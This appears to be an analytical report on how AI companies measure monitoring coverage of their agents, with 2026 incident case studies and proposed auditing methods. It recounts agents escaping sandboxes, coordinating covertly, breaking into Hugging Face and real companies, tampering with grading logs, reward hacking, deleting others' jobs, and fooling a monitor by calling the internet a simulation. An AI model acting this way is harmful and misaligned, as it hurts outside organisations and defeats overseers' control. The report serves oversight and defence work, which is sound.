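The timing of visits affects what evaluators find. A company that chooses the date may invite them when it expects a good result, and a fixed schedule gives it time to prepare. Unannounced visits avoid both problems but are hard to arrange when evaluators need security vetting and company laptops. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, because monitoring systems change too quickly for an occasional visit to give lasting assurance. American regulators already do this in other industries, keeping at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a continuous presence at the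 largest banks.

Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company, or hope to work for it. Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making evaluators wait before they can take a job there. Employees may also hold back when an evaluator is in the room. There are few qualified evaluators, so a permanent team at one company could mean less testing at others.

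### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator can find a gap that the public never hears about, so Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. These would include the methods, the evidence and any recommendations the company hasn't followed. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company failed to fix would go to its board and, in the worst cases, to a government body.

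Earlier arrangements gave companies more control. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

The newer agreements have better terms, at least as stated. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR employees' reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

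OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. More organisations may notice more problems, but much of the information inside an AI company could count as confidential, and an agreed scope can leave out the same surfaces as a coverage figure.

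Anthropic removed its description of known weaknesses in the monitoring from the public version of its April report, partly because future models might read it in their training data or find it in a search. It made the full text available to its technical staff and said that some outside reviewers would also see it and comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Publishing the details of such weaknesses could make them more dangerous, so a trusted reviewer is probably the best check the public can get.

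### Proof that a control exists, or proof that it works?

The law could make companies publish better figures, but the main provisions on outside scrutiny and internal use don't require them to report coverage or catch rates. Charnock and colleagues quote three sets of rules.

| Rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
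| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether its safeguards against them are effective, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | If it has signed the code, ensure that qualified independent evaluators test its models |

California's reporting duty is the most relevant because it concerns the internal use of AI. But each company summarizes its own assessment, so it could report that it monitors nearly all coding traffic and omit how often the monitor fails. The state would at least receive regular reports, which it could compare with later evidence.

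Illinois's law mentions effectiveness directly, but it requires the company to describe its approach to having effectiveness assessed, and the yearly audit checks compliance with the law's requirements. An auditor could find that a company has published a suitable document and followed it without ever planting an attack to see whether the monitor catches it. A company that promised a minimum catch rate in that document would give the auditor a more specific claim to test, but would also take on a risk that its competitors could avoid.

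The European code requires outside testing only of the model. Such a test may show that a model can break into computer systems, but not whether the developer would notice if it did so during an internal project. That depends on the logs, the monitors and the people who read the flags.

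## Which AI activity went uncovered in 2026, and what followed?

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies watched these tests less closely than their ordinary coding work. Anthropic also found that contractors had used its models for eleven months without its filters against biological weapons.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

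Well before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company used them mainly for internal coding, which its 99.9% figure refers to, and less for research work such as training and evaluations.

The incident happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find security flaws and write code to exploit them. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox meant to keep agents away from the internet and the company's other systems. It switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI monitored the research network with ordinary security tools, but it did not monitor the agents' reasoning.

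The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's own testing, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and left each other notes on a shared server that supplied software. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solvable one. Most of the risk within this evaluation therefore came from a minority of runs.

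Agents reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset system, gained administrator-level access to other systems, and copied credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

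Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, the two companies realised they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before that.

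| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the shared server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response | About 46 days |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network during an ExploitGym run, and again using the message board | They investigated, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | 14 days |
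| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account on the server, after heavy agent activity had made it crash | They took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws they had found, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July | 6 days |

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time to stop an evaluation, so the claim supports wider coverage. However, OpenAI made it already knowing what had happened, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

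The existing tools had also given staff much more than a day's warning. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the server to communicate, but the run continued. Even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. One more alert might not have stopped the run either.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They would probably have paused the June run under this rule, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. The rule may matter as much as the extra monitoring.

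Responding earlier might also have changed how the model behaved. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the first one existed. OpenAI found that a habit of probing its systems grew during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, because the training sometimes rewarded probing.

OpenAI's records were better than its responses. Agents sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of their work, mostly to fool the grading software, but OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs its monitors read.

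An overall coverage figure would hardly have revealed the gap, even if it had included evaluations. METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. If a company monitored 999,000 of a million coding sessions, adding 1,300 unmonitored ones would lower its coverage from 99.9% to 99.8%, a change few people would notice. Reporting coverage of cybersecurity evaluations separately, as 0%, would have made the gap much harder to overlook. That figure wouldn't have predicted the attack, but somebody might have asked why the company wasn't monitoring agents whose task was to hack.

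### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web, which quotes Anthropic's August risk report at length, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, people outside the company talk to its models and rate their answers, partly to help train them.

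About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors that employed them vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone trying to make a known type of weapon.

The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flags could have found a harmful conversation.

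It is unclear what led Anthropic to discover the gap. An outside tip in April exposed a different problem on the same platforms: a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

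To look for harm from the eleven-month gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms.

| Source of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 rated high risk | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No figure |
| Contractors whose job was to try to get harmful answers ("red-teaming") | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

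Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served a harmless or harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is weakest for red-teaming work at vendors, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic says that, before April, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The role would also have given that person a good excuse for asking about pathogens. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, they had an 8% chance of reading any given flagged transcript. If ten of the 378 were malicious, they had a 57% chance of reading at least one of those ten. Anthropic argues that an attacker would need help repeatedly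 over several weeks, which would probably leave many transcripts to find.

A coverage figure would have given no warning, because Anthropic had left its human feedback platforms out of its list of places where its models could do harm. It now admits that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its estimate of the risk that known types of chemical and biological weapons posed in February, from "very low" to "low".

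A count of flags on each platform might have worked better. Sonnet 5 later flagged hundreds of red-teaming conversations as suspicious, but the classifiers recorded nothing at the time. When people are paid to attack a filter and it records no flags for months, the most likely explanation is that the filter is off. However, the count would have helped only if someone had remembered that the platforms should have a filter.

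Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about its own knowledge. It says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### The evaluations that Anthropic missed

Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it had generally used automated tools to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

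OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its evaluation transcripts. The review began two days later, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents.

That search missed some transcripts with internet access, according to *Alignment assessment*, Anthropic's later account of the incidents. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

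All four took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection in the partner's test environment had been left open by mistake.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
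| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

Reviewing a sample afterwards was a poor way to find these incidents because they involved only seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 7% chance of reading any of the seven. Reviewing 10% would have raised the chance to 52%. Any such review would also have come too late to prevent the harm. Monitoring the runs live would have left time to intervene, since each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

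One of the incidents dates from January, so the longest delay before discovery was about seven months, more than twice the three months that Casar's office had complained about.

A coverage figure for each type of evaluation would have shown that Anthropic was reading few of these transcripts in time to act. Anthropic's April report had already mentioned this gap. Third-party tests are easier to leave out of the count because someone else runs them and may hold the records. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs the agents took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had yet to review the transcripts when it published its own report, although Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

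When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the transcripts of its own four incidents, they failed to flag the worst one, the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that the internet around it was a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harming no one. Even 100% coverage would therefore have given a catch rate of zero for that incident. But Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably.

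### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also had trouble acting on warnings about its training. If the practice tasks in a training environment are badly made, a model may earn rewards for cheating. Automated monitors check for this and flag suspect environments, and people decide what to do about them. Anthropic says these reviewers sometimes mistook a valid flag for a false alarm, so a flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

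Volume seems to have been part of the problem. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff and tools could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During that month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and removed them until they were fixed.

A coverage figure would have looked healthy here, because the monitors had checked these environments and raised the right concern.

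What harm followed is less clear. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model would break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations, while Anthropic's released models behaved much better. The experiment shows that training heavily on flawed environments can produce this sort of behaviour, but it can't establish how much the smaller amount in ordinary training contributed to the break-ins.

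### Agents that nobody was logging

Monitoring of everyday internal work also had gaps. METR found early in 2026 that Anthropic was not monitoring internal traffic outside its Claude Code tool, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR and Redwood Research's estimate of 75% to 94% for OpenAI's stronger models suggests that OpenAI had a similar problem outside its main coding tool.

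In one case at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without the usual permission checks because of some old instructions. The company found out about these agents because one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs.

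Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record to check. Because the activity wasn't monitored, nobody received a warning, and Anthropic can't now tell whether the deletion was an honest mistake or something worse.

In February, Anthropic described its coverage partly as a share of employees. Such a figure counts an employee whose agents can reach important systems the same as one whose agents can't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's admission that its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers. Anthropic later extended its monitoring, which may have closed some of that gap.

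### Three faults that need different repairs

In each of these cases, harmful or risky activity continued for longer than it should have. Sometimes the company had left a surface out of its count, sometimes it knew about the surface but hadn't extended the control to it, and sometimes the control worked but nobody acted on the flag. Fixing each of these faults affects the coverage figure differently.

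| Fault | Example | Repair | What the repair does to the coverage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surface is missing from the denominator | Anthropic's human-feedback platforms | Add it to the list, then cover it | Falls at first, then recovers |
| A listed surface lacks the control | Most of Anthropic's evaluations | Extend the control | Rises |
| Nobody acts on a flag | OpenAI's evaluation run in June | Change who must stop the activity, and when | Nothing |

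Adding a forgotten platform to the list lowers coverage even though the agents are no more dangerous than before, just as finding old software flaws lowers a firm's patching figure. A manager with a coverage target would therefore have a reason not to look for forgotten platforms.

The incident involved more than one fault. OpenAI's published figure left out the cybersecurity evaluations, its reasoning monitors did not read them, and its staff let a run continue after other tools had raised an alarm. Fixing only one of these faults might not have been enough. If OpenAI had extended its monitors but kept making decisions as it did in June, staff might have let the run continue despite a fourth warning.

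### Why these cases are a biased sample

When a monitor stops an agent early, there is usually no incident to report, so news reports and companies' disclosures contain too few cases from surfaces where the control worked. The cases above are therefore weak evidence that unmonitored activity is far more dangerous than monitored activity.

Suppose agents start 20 harmful actions, ten on monitored surfaces and ten on unmonitored ones. The company stops eight of those on monitored surfaces. That leaves 12 incidents, ten of them (83%) on unmonitored surfaces, although agents misbehaved equally often on both.

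The bias can also go the other way, because a company is less likely to notice harm where it isn't monitoring. If only three of the ten unmonitored incidents become public, the public sees two incidents from monitored surfaces and three from unmonitored ones. The monitor looks almost useless, even though it stopped 80% of the harm it could have stopped.

Most of the 2026 cases came to light because a server crashed, jobs disappeared, or another company made an announcement. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic, which argues that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model but did not notice three break-ins until events at OpenAI led it to search.

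Companies that search harder will tend to report more incidents. Anthropic's disclosures are partly a result of searching 481 million transcripts, and a company that never looked would have fewer incidents to report. The search is also better evidence that there were no further break-ins of this kind than a lack of reports would be. But its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an agent that did its damage entirely inside the company.

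## How can a firm build a coverage figure that tracks risk?

Anthropic searched its evaluation transcripts for break-ins only after OpenAI had announced one. A firm can look for such gaps routinely if it builds its coverage figure to show them. It should start with the total, because an error there distorts every percentage calculated from it.

### Count agents from a record the monitor doesn't keep

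The denominator of a coverage figure has to come from a record that doesn't depend on the monitor. If a firm divides the sessions its monitor received by the sessions in the monitor's own log, the result will be close to 100%, however many agents the monitor misses. Bills for computing power are a good choice, because no agent can run without it. Network records and the list of agents' passwords and keys can also help.

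The total should also come from a record that agents can't easily change. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, because some environments had reset and some runs had ended early. A total based on the transcripts would have left out that activity. Charnock and colleagues add that in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from the real ones.

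OpenAI is now setting up the same basic monitoring of accounts, networks and machine management across its research environments. This monitoring is for security, but its records could also provide the denominator for a coverage figure, since they don't depend on an agent's transcript.

Most of the work is matching the records. A bill lists hours of processor time, and someone has to trace those hours to particular sessions. A bill may also show that an outside partner used a model, but not whether the model was working as an agent.

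### Estimate how many agents are on no list

Even two good records may omit some of the same agents, and *capture-recapture* estimates how many. A Danish zoologist, C. G. J. Petersen, first used it in the 1890s to count plaice in a fjord, and epidemiologists now use it to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported.

Suppose one log lists 800 agent deployments, another lists 500, and 400 appear in both. The first log contains 400 of the 500 deployments in the second, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all deployments, the total is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. In general, with n₁ items on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimated total is

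N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two logs together list 900 different deployments out of an estimated 1,000, so about 100 are on neither. If the firm monitors 720 deployments, its coverage is 90% measured against the first log, 80% against the combined logs and 72% against the estimated total.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested the method on deaths at work in Norway, which employers must report by law. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths for 2000 to 2003. Comparing its list with death certificates gave an estimate of 246, and comparing it with public compensation claims gave 265. When the researchers linked all three registers and a fourth from insurers, they found 246 deaths, 30% of which the inspectorate had missed. Both estimates were close to that total, though each used only two lists.

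The inspectorate tended to miss deaths in road traffic, in health and social services, and in the military. An AI firm's logs will probably also miss whole kinds of work rather than a random selection.

A firm has to match its lists item by item, because lists with similar totals can contain different items. Gjertsen and colleagues cite a study of two Norwegian registers that recorded similar numbers of tuberculosis deaths. Compared with the tuberculosis register, the mortality register had missed about a third of the deaths and wrongly included about as many others.

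The method's biggest weakness is that both lists may miss the same agents. In the formula, a large overlap implies that the lists are nearly complete, but they may overlap because the firm's standard launch tool writes to both. An agent that an engineer starts by hand might then appear in neither. If there are 300 such agents, the estimated total stays at 1,000, while the true total is 1,300 and coverage is 55%.

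Disease registers have the same problem. In the Belgian study *Legionnaires’ disease*, the microbiologists who supplied the second list were also legally required to report cases to the first. The researchers warn that this could make the number of cases look too low and the reporting too complete. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to tell whether they depend on each other. The Norwegian team expected its registers to depend on each other, but found no clear sign of this when it tested three of them. However, a third log can't help with agents that no log records.

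The estimate can also be too high if the two logs overlap very little because one covers mostly cloud machines and the other mostly office computers. Failing to recognise two records of the same agent has the same effect, so each agent needs the same identifier in every log.

In the example, random error alone would put the total between about 970 and 1,030. Shared blind spots could easily cause a larger undercount, so it is safer to read the result as at least 1,000, unless each log tends to cover cases that the other does not.

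### Sort surfaces by the harm they could do

A firm can probably sort sessions into high, medium and low risk instead of giving each one a precise harm score, since people who disagree about a score by a factor of ten may still agree on the group.

Questions of fact make the sorting harder to dispute. Can the agent reach the internet, the model weights or the settings that control monitoring? Can it start other agents? Has the firm switched off safeguards, as it might for a hacking test? How long can the agent keep working? There is some evidence that the last question matters. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the unauthorised message board.

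For each group, the firm then reports the average coverage across sessions and the lowest coverage of any surface. Suppose the high-risk group contains 9,900 sessions on a surface with full coverage and 100 on a surface with none. The average is 99%, so a reader needs the lowest figure, 0%, to see that one surface has no coverage.

OpenAI uses tiers of this kind for its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, which might be capable of critical cyberattacks, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

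OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a firm has good reason to cover its high-risk group first. OpenAI's system has several stages, in which detectors that use little computing power check everything and pass suspicious activity to investigators that use more. A firm with such a system should state which stage its coverage figure refers to.

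A firm can easily manipulate the lowest figure by redrawing the boundaries between surfaces. If the firm in the example merges its two high-risk surfaces, the lowest coverage rises from 0% to 99% without any new monitoring. To prevent this, the firm can set its list of surfaces before each reporting period and publish any later changes.

### Keep exemptions in the total

Some sessions will go unmonitored for good reasons, such as a privacy rule that the monitor can't yet meet. The firm should still count these sessions in the denominator and list each exemption separately, with the number of sessions, the reason, a named owner and an expiry date. Readers can then calculate coverage with or without the exempt sessions.

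The expiry date matters because people forget exceptions. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on its feedback platforms stayed in place for eleven months. If it had expired every 90 days, somebody would have had to renew it three times and might have asked where it applied. But a written register would have helped only if Anthropic had known the setting affected those platforms. A setting that turns itself off on its expiry date is safer than a register entry because the exception ends even if nobody remembers it.

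When an exemption expires, useful work may stop, so managers will feel pressure to renew it without much thought. To guard against this, a firm can let the owner renew an exemption once and require a more senior person to approve any further renewals.

A firm can also pause the work until it has a suitable control. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped many research workloads and restarted them as they met its new security requirements. In mid-August a significant number were still paused, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Pausing may be the right default for the high-risk group, though few firms would do it for a document assistant.

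### Plant harmful examples and follow them to the end

A firm needs to pair its coverage figure with a measure of whether the control works. It can apply mutation testing to the whole system by planting artificial attacks in its agents' normal traffic and recording how many the monitor flags, how many reach a person, how many that person recognises, and how long each stage takes.

Pistillo and colleagues propose spreading planted flaws across all agent activity and reporting the share that neither monitors nor people catch. Some flaws would land on unmonitored surfaces, so the figure would reflect gaps in coverage. They note that other industries already have to run similar tests. American airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results are known to the organisers but not to the laboratory.

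They also suggest measuring three delays: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to repair. A sudden rise in flags can greatly lengthen the delay between flag and review. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but the average delay in a normal week would not show how well it would cope.

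The share of planted attacks that reach a person is a more useful coverage figure than the share of all flags that do, because the firm knows every planted attack deserved attention.

A test that is too easy to measure a control's catch rate can still show whether the control is running. A program could send each surface a daily message that the control must flag. If no flag arrives, the control is off. Such a test could have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms within a day. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work.

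### Make the planted tests hard to recognise

Realistic tests take a lot of work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, began slipping fake cases into its normal work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff invented suspects and addresses, obtained real police case numbers, and copied the usual packaging and wording. For fingerprint tests, employees registered their own prints in the local database under false names. By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 of these cases, and its analysts spotted only 51 as tests.

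The disguise matters because people work differently when they know somebody is testing them. In a 1977 American study cited by Hundl and colleagues, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes a related problem where a laboratory analyses a test sample several times and reports the average, though it would analyse an ordinary sample only once. An AI firm would make the same mistake if it ran its monitor five times on each planted attack and once on everything else. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

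Tests that are too easy can be even more misleading. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine tests in which firearms experts decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Experts usually err on 1% or less of these tests. But a 2023 test included three bullets from a different gun that were hard to rule out, and experts wrongly matched them to the gun in question 19% of the time. A fourth bullet was easy because it came from a visibly different type of gun, and 98% of experts gave the right answer.

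About half of the answers on the three hard bullets were "inconclusive". If we leave those out, 37% of the rest were wrong. A firm faces a similar choice when its monitor gives a planted attack a middling score, so it should decide beforehand whether that counts as a catch.

Software security offers a closer comparison. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. The fuzzers found artificial bugs faster than real ones, but the artificial bugs were still useful for revealing the strengths and weaknesses of different fuzzers.

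The catch rate on planted tests is probably higher than the rate for real attacks, but it can show whether a new monitor is better than the old one. The rate is more believable if the tests match real sessions in length, tools and clutter. Some tests should come from people who didn't build the monitor, and some should copy real incidents.

The number of tests also matters. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted attacks, its true catch rate on attacks of that kind could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so a rise to 84% next quarter would be weak evidence that the monitor had improved.

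### Read a sample of what the monitor missed

Planted tests show how the control handles attacks that someone thought of. To learn what happens in sessions the control doesn't cover, people have to read a random sample of them.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen uncovered sessions and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all uncovered sessions is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other sample sizes with no harmful sessions found, dividing three by the number of sessions read gives nearly the same limit as the formula.

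A rate of 0.1% may still be far too high. In a million uncovered sessions it would mean 1,000 harmful ones.

| Sessions read, with nothing found | Highest plausible rate | Harmful sessions this allows per million | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 hours |

These limits assume that readers recognise every harmful session. If they miss half, each limit doubles. The sample also excludes sessions that left no readable record, which may include the most worrying ones.

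A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's seven harmful runs. For harm this rare, a firm needs an AI model to read every transcript and people to check how much it misses. A sample is better suited to finding common problems, such as a surface where agents routinely have permissions they don't need.

The firm can get more from the same review hours by reading a larger share of its high-risk sessions. It should then report each risk group separately, because finding no problems in a sample of routine coding shows nothing about hacking tests.

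### Separate the people who count from the people who are judged

All these measures depend on honest counting. In Houston, the planted tests are run by the quality division, which reports directly to the laboratory's executives and is separate from the sections that analyse evidence. An AI firm could likewise have its internal auditors calculate coverage, approve exemptions and choose the planted tests, while the monitoring team works on improving the results.

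This separation is hard to maintain completely. Houston's firearms managers create the evidence for their own section's tests and review the results, presumably because few others have the skills. The engineer who built an AI monitor may likewise be the best person to write a convincing attack on it. The auditors could let that engineer suggest attacks but choose for themselves which to use and when.

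Who pays for testing can also affect how hard the tests are. Scurich and Albright report that the president of the company that produced the firearms tests acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. A firm that hires outside testers could reduce such pressure by having its board choose them and set their fee.

For the first few reporting periods, the firm should use the figure only to find gaps. Early totals will change as people discover missing agents, so a bonus tied to the early figures would partly reward teams for having incomplete lists. The firm can set targets once the totals settle, starting with the high-risk group.

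Finding a forgotten surface also has to benefit the person who finds it, even though doing so lowers coverage. The firm can report one figure for the old list of surfaces and another for the new list, and judge the team on how quickly it covers the additions. It might also pay for each discovery. To stop people creating surfaces just to "find" them, it could pay only for those that existed before the scheme began or that another team set up.

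A worse figure may be good news if it reflects better reporting. Norway's labour inspectorate improved its reporting after 2004, and later suggested that this might partly explain why the recorded death rate at work hadn't fallen between 2001 and 2014. Punishing the inspectorate for that result would have discouraged it from looking for unrecorded deaths. Gjertsen and colleagues list fear of negative consequences among the reasons that work injuries go unreported.

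They also note that some formerly socialist countries reported far higher rates of fatal work injuries than western Europe, but not of non-fatal ones. Deaths are harder to hide, so many non-fatal injuries probably went unreported. Similarly, if a surface has had a serious incident but almost no minor flags, the firm should check whether its monitor is working there.

### If risk groups can be gamed too, why not keep one simple number?

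A team can still game the figure by arguing that its surface belongs in a lower-risk group. But the attempt is easier to see, because the team has to make a claim that an auditor can test, such as that an agent can't reach the internet. With numerical weights, a team could instead lower a harm score from 300 to 200, and an auditor would struggle to prove it wrong. If the firm does use weights, it can recalculate the result with the doubtful ones ten times higher and ten times lower. If this changes which surface looks worst, the weights are too uncertain to show which one is worst.

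A single coverage target is easier to enforce than several, and it may be the best choice for a firm that monitors very little. A long report also gives managers more numbers to choose from when they want to look good.

A simple rule can apply to every case instead of setting an average. "No high-risk agent runs without a monitor" is easier to enforce than "95% of sessions must have a monitor", because an inspector who finds one unmonitored high-risk agent has found a violation. OpenAI's requirements for Astra have this form. A firm could enforce such a rule strictly and use its other measures to find problems rather than to set bonuses. It should also publish the same measures every time, so that it can't drop one when the result is bad.

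### A one-page report for an imaginary firm

Larkfield is an invented AI company. Its report for July to September 2026 might look like this.

Larkfield's session log lists 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which a monitor received 950,200, or 95.0%. Auditors drew 20,000 sessions from the computing bills and found 19,200 of them in the log, which suggests a true total of about 1,042,000 and coverage of 91%. That coverage estimate will be too high if agents are running on contractors' own machines, because neither the log nor the bills would include those sessions.

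| Risk group | Surface | Sessions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hacking evaluations | 4,000 | 95% |
| High | Agents on training machines | 16,000 | 80% |
| High | Evaluations run by partners | 2,000 | 30% |
| Medium | Main coding tool | 900,000 | 99% |
| Medium | Custom research setups | 30,000 | 60% |
| Low | Document assistants without network access | 48,000 | 50% |

In the high-risk group, average coverage is 78% and the lowest is 30%. In the medium-risk group, the average is 98% and the lowest is 60%.

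The table counts exempt sessions as uncovered. Leaving them out would raise overall coverage to 98.4%.

| Exempt sessions | Number | Reason | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run by partners | 1,400 | Partner holds the logs | Head of evaluations | 31 December 2026 |
| Research with user data | 9,000 | Monitor lacks privacy protections | Head of research systems | 31 January 2027 |
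| Document assistants | 24,000 | No access beyond temporary files | Head of office software | 31 March 2027 |

Auditors planted 100 attacks in monitored sessions in each of the two higher-risk groups. The last row is average coverage multiplied by the share of these attacks that staff stopped in time, assuming that sessions within a group are equally risky.

| Result | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
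| Monitor flagged the attack | 70 | 90 |
| Flag reached a person | 56 | 80 |
| Person recognised the attack | 49 | 72 |
| Staff stopped it in time | 42 | 60 |
| Median time from action to flag | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time from flag to review | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Median time from review to stop | 35 minutes | 1 hour |
| Estimated interception rate | 33% | 59% |

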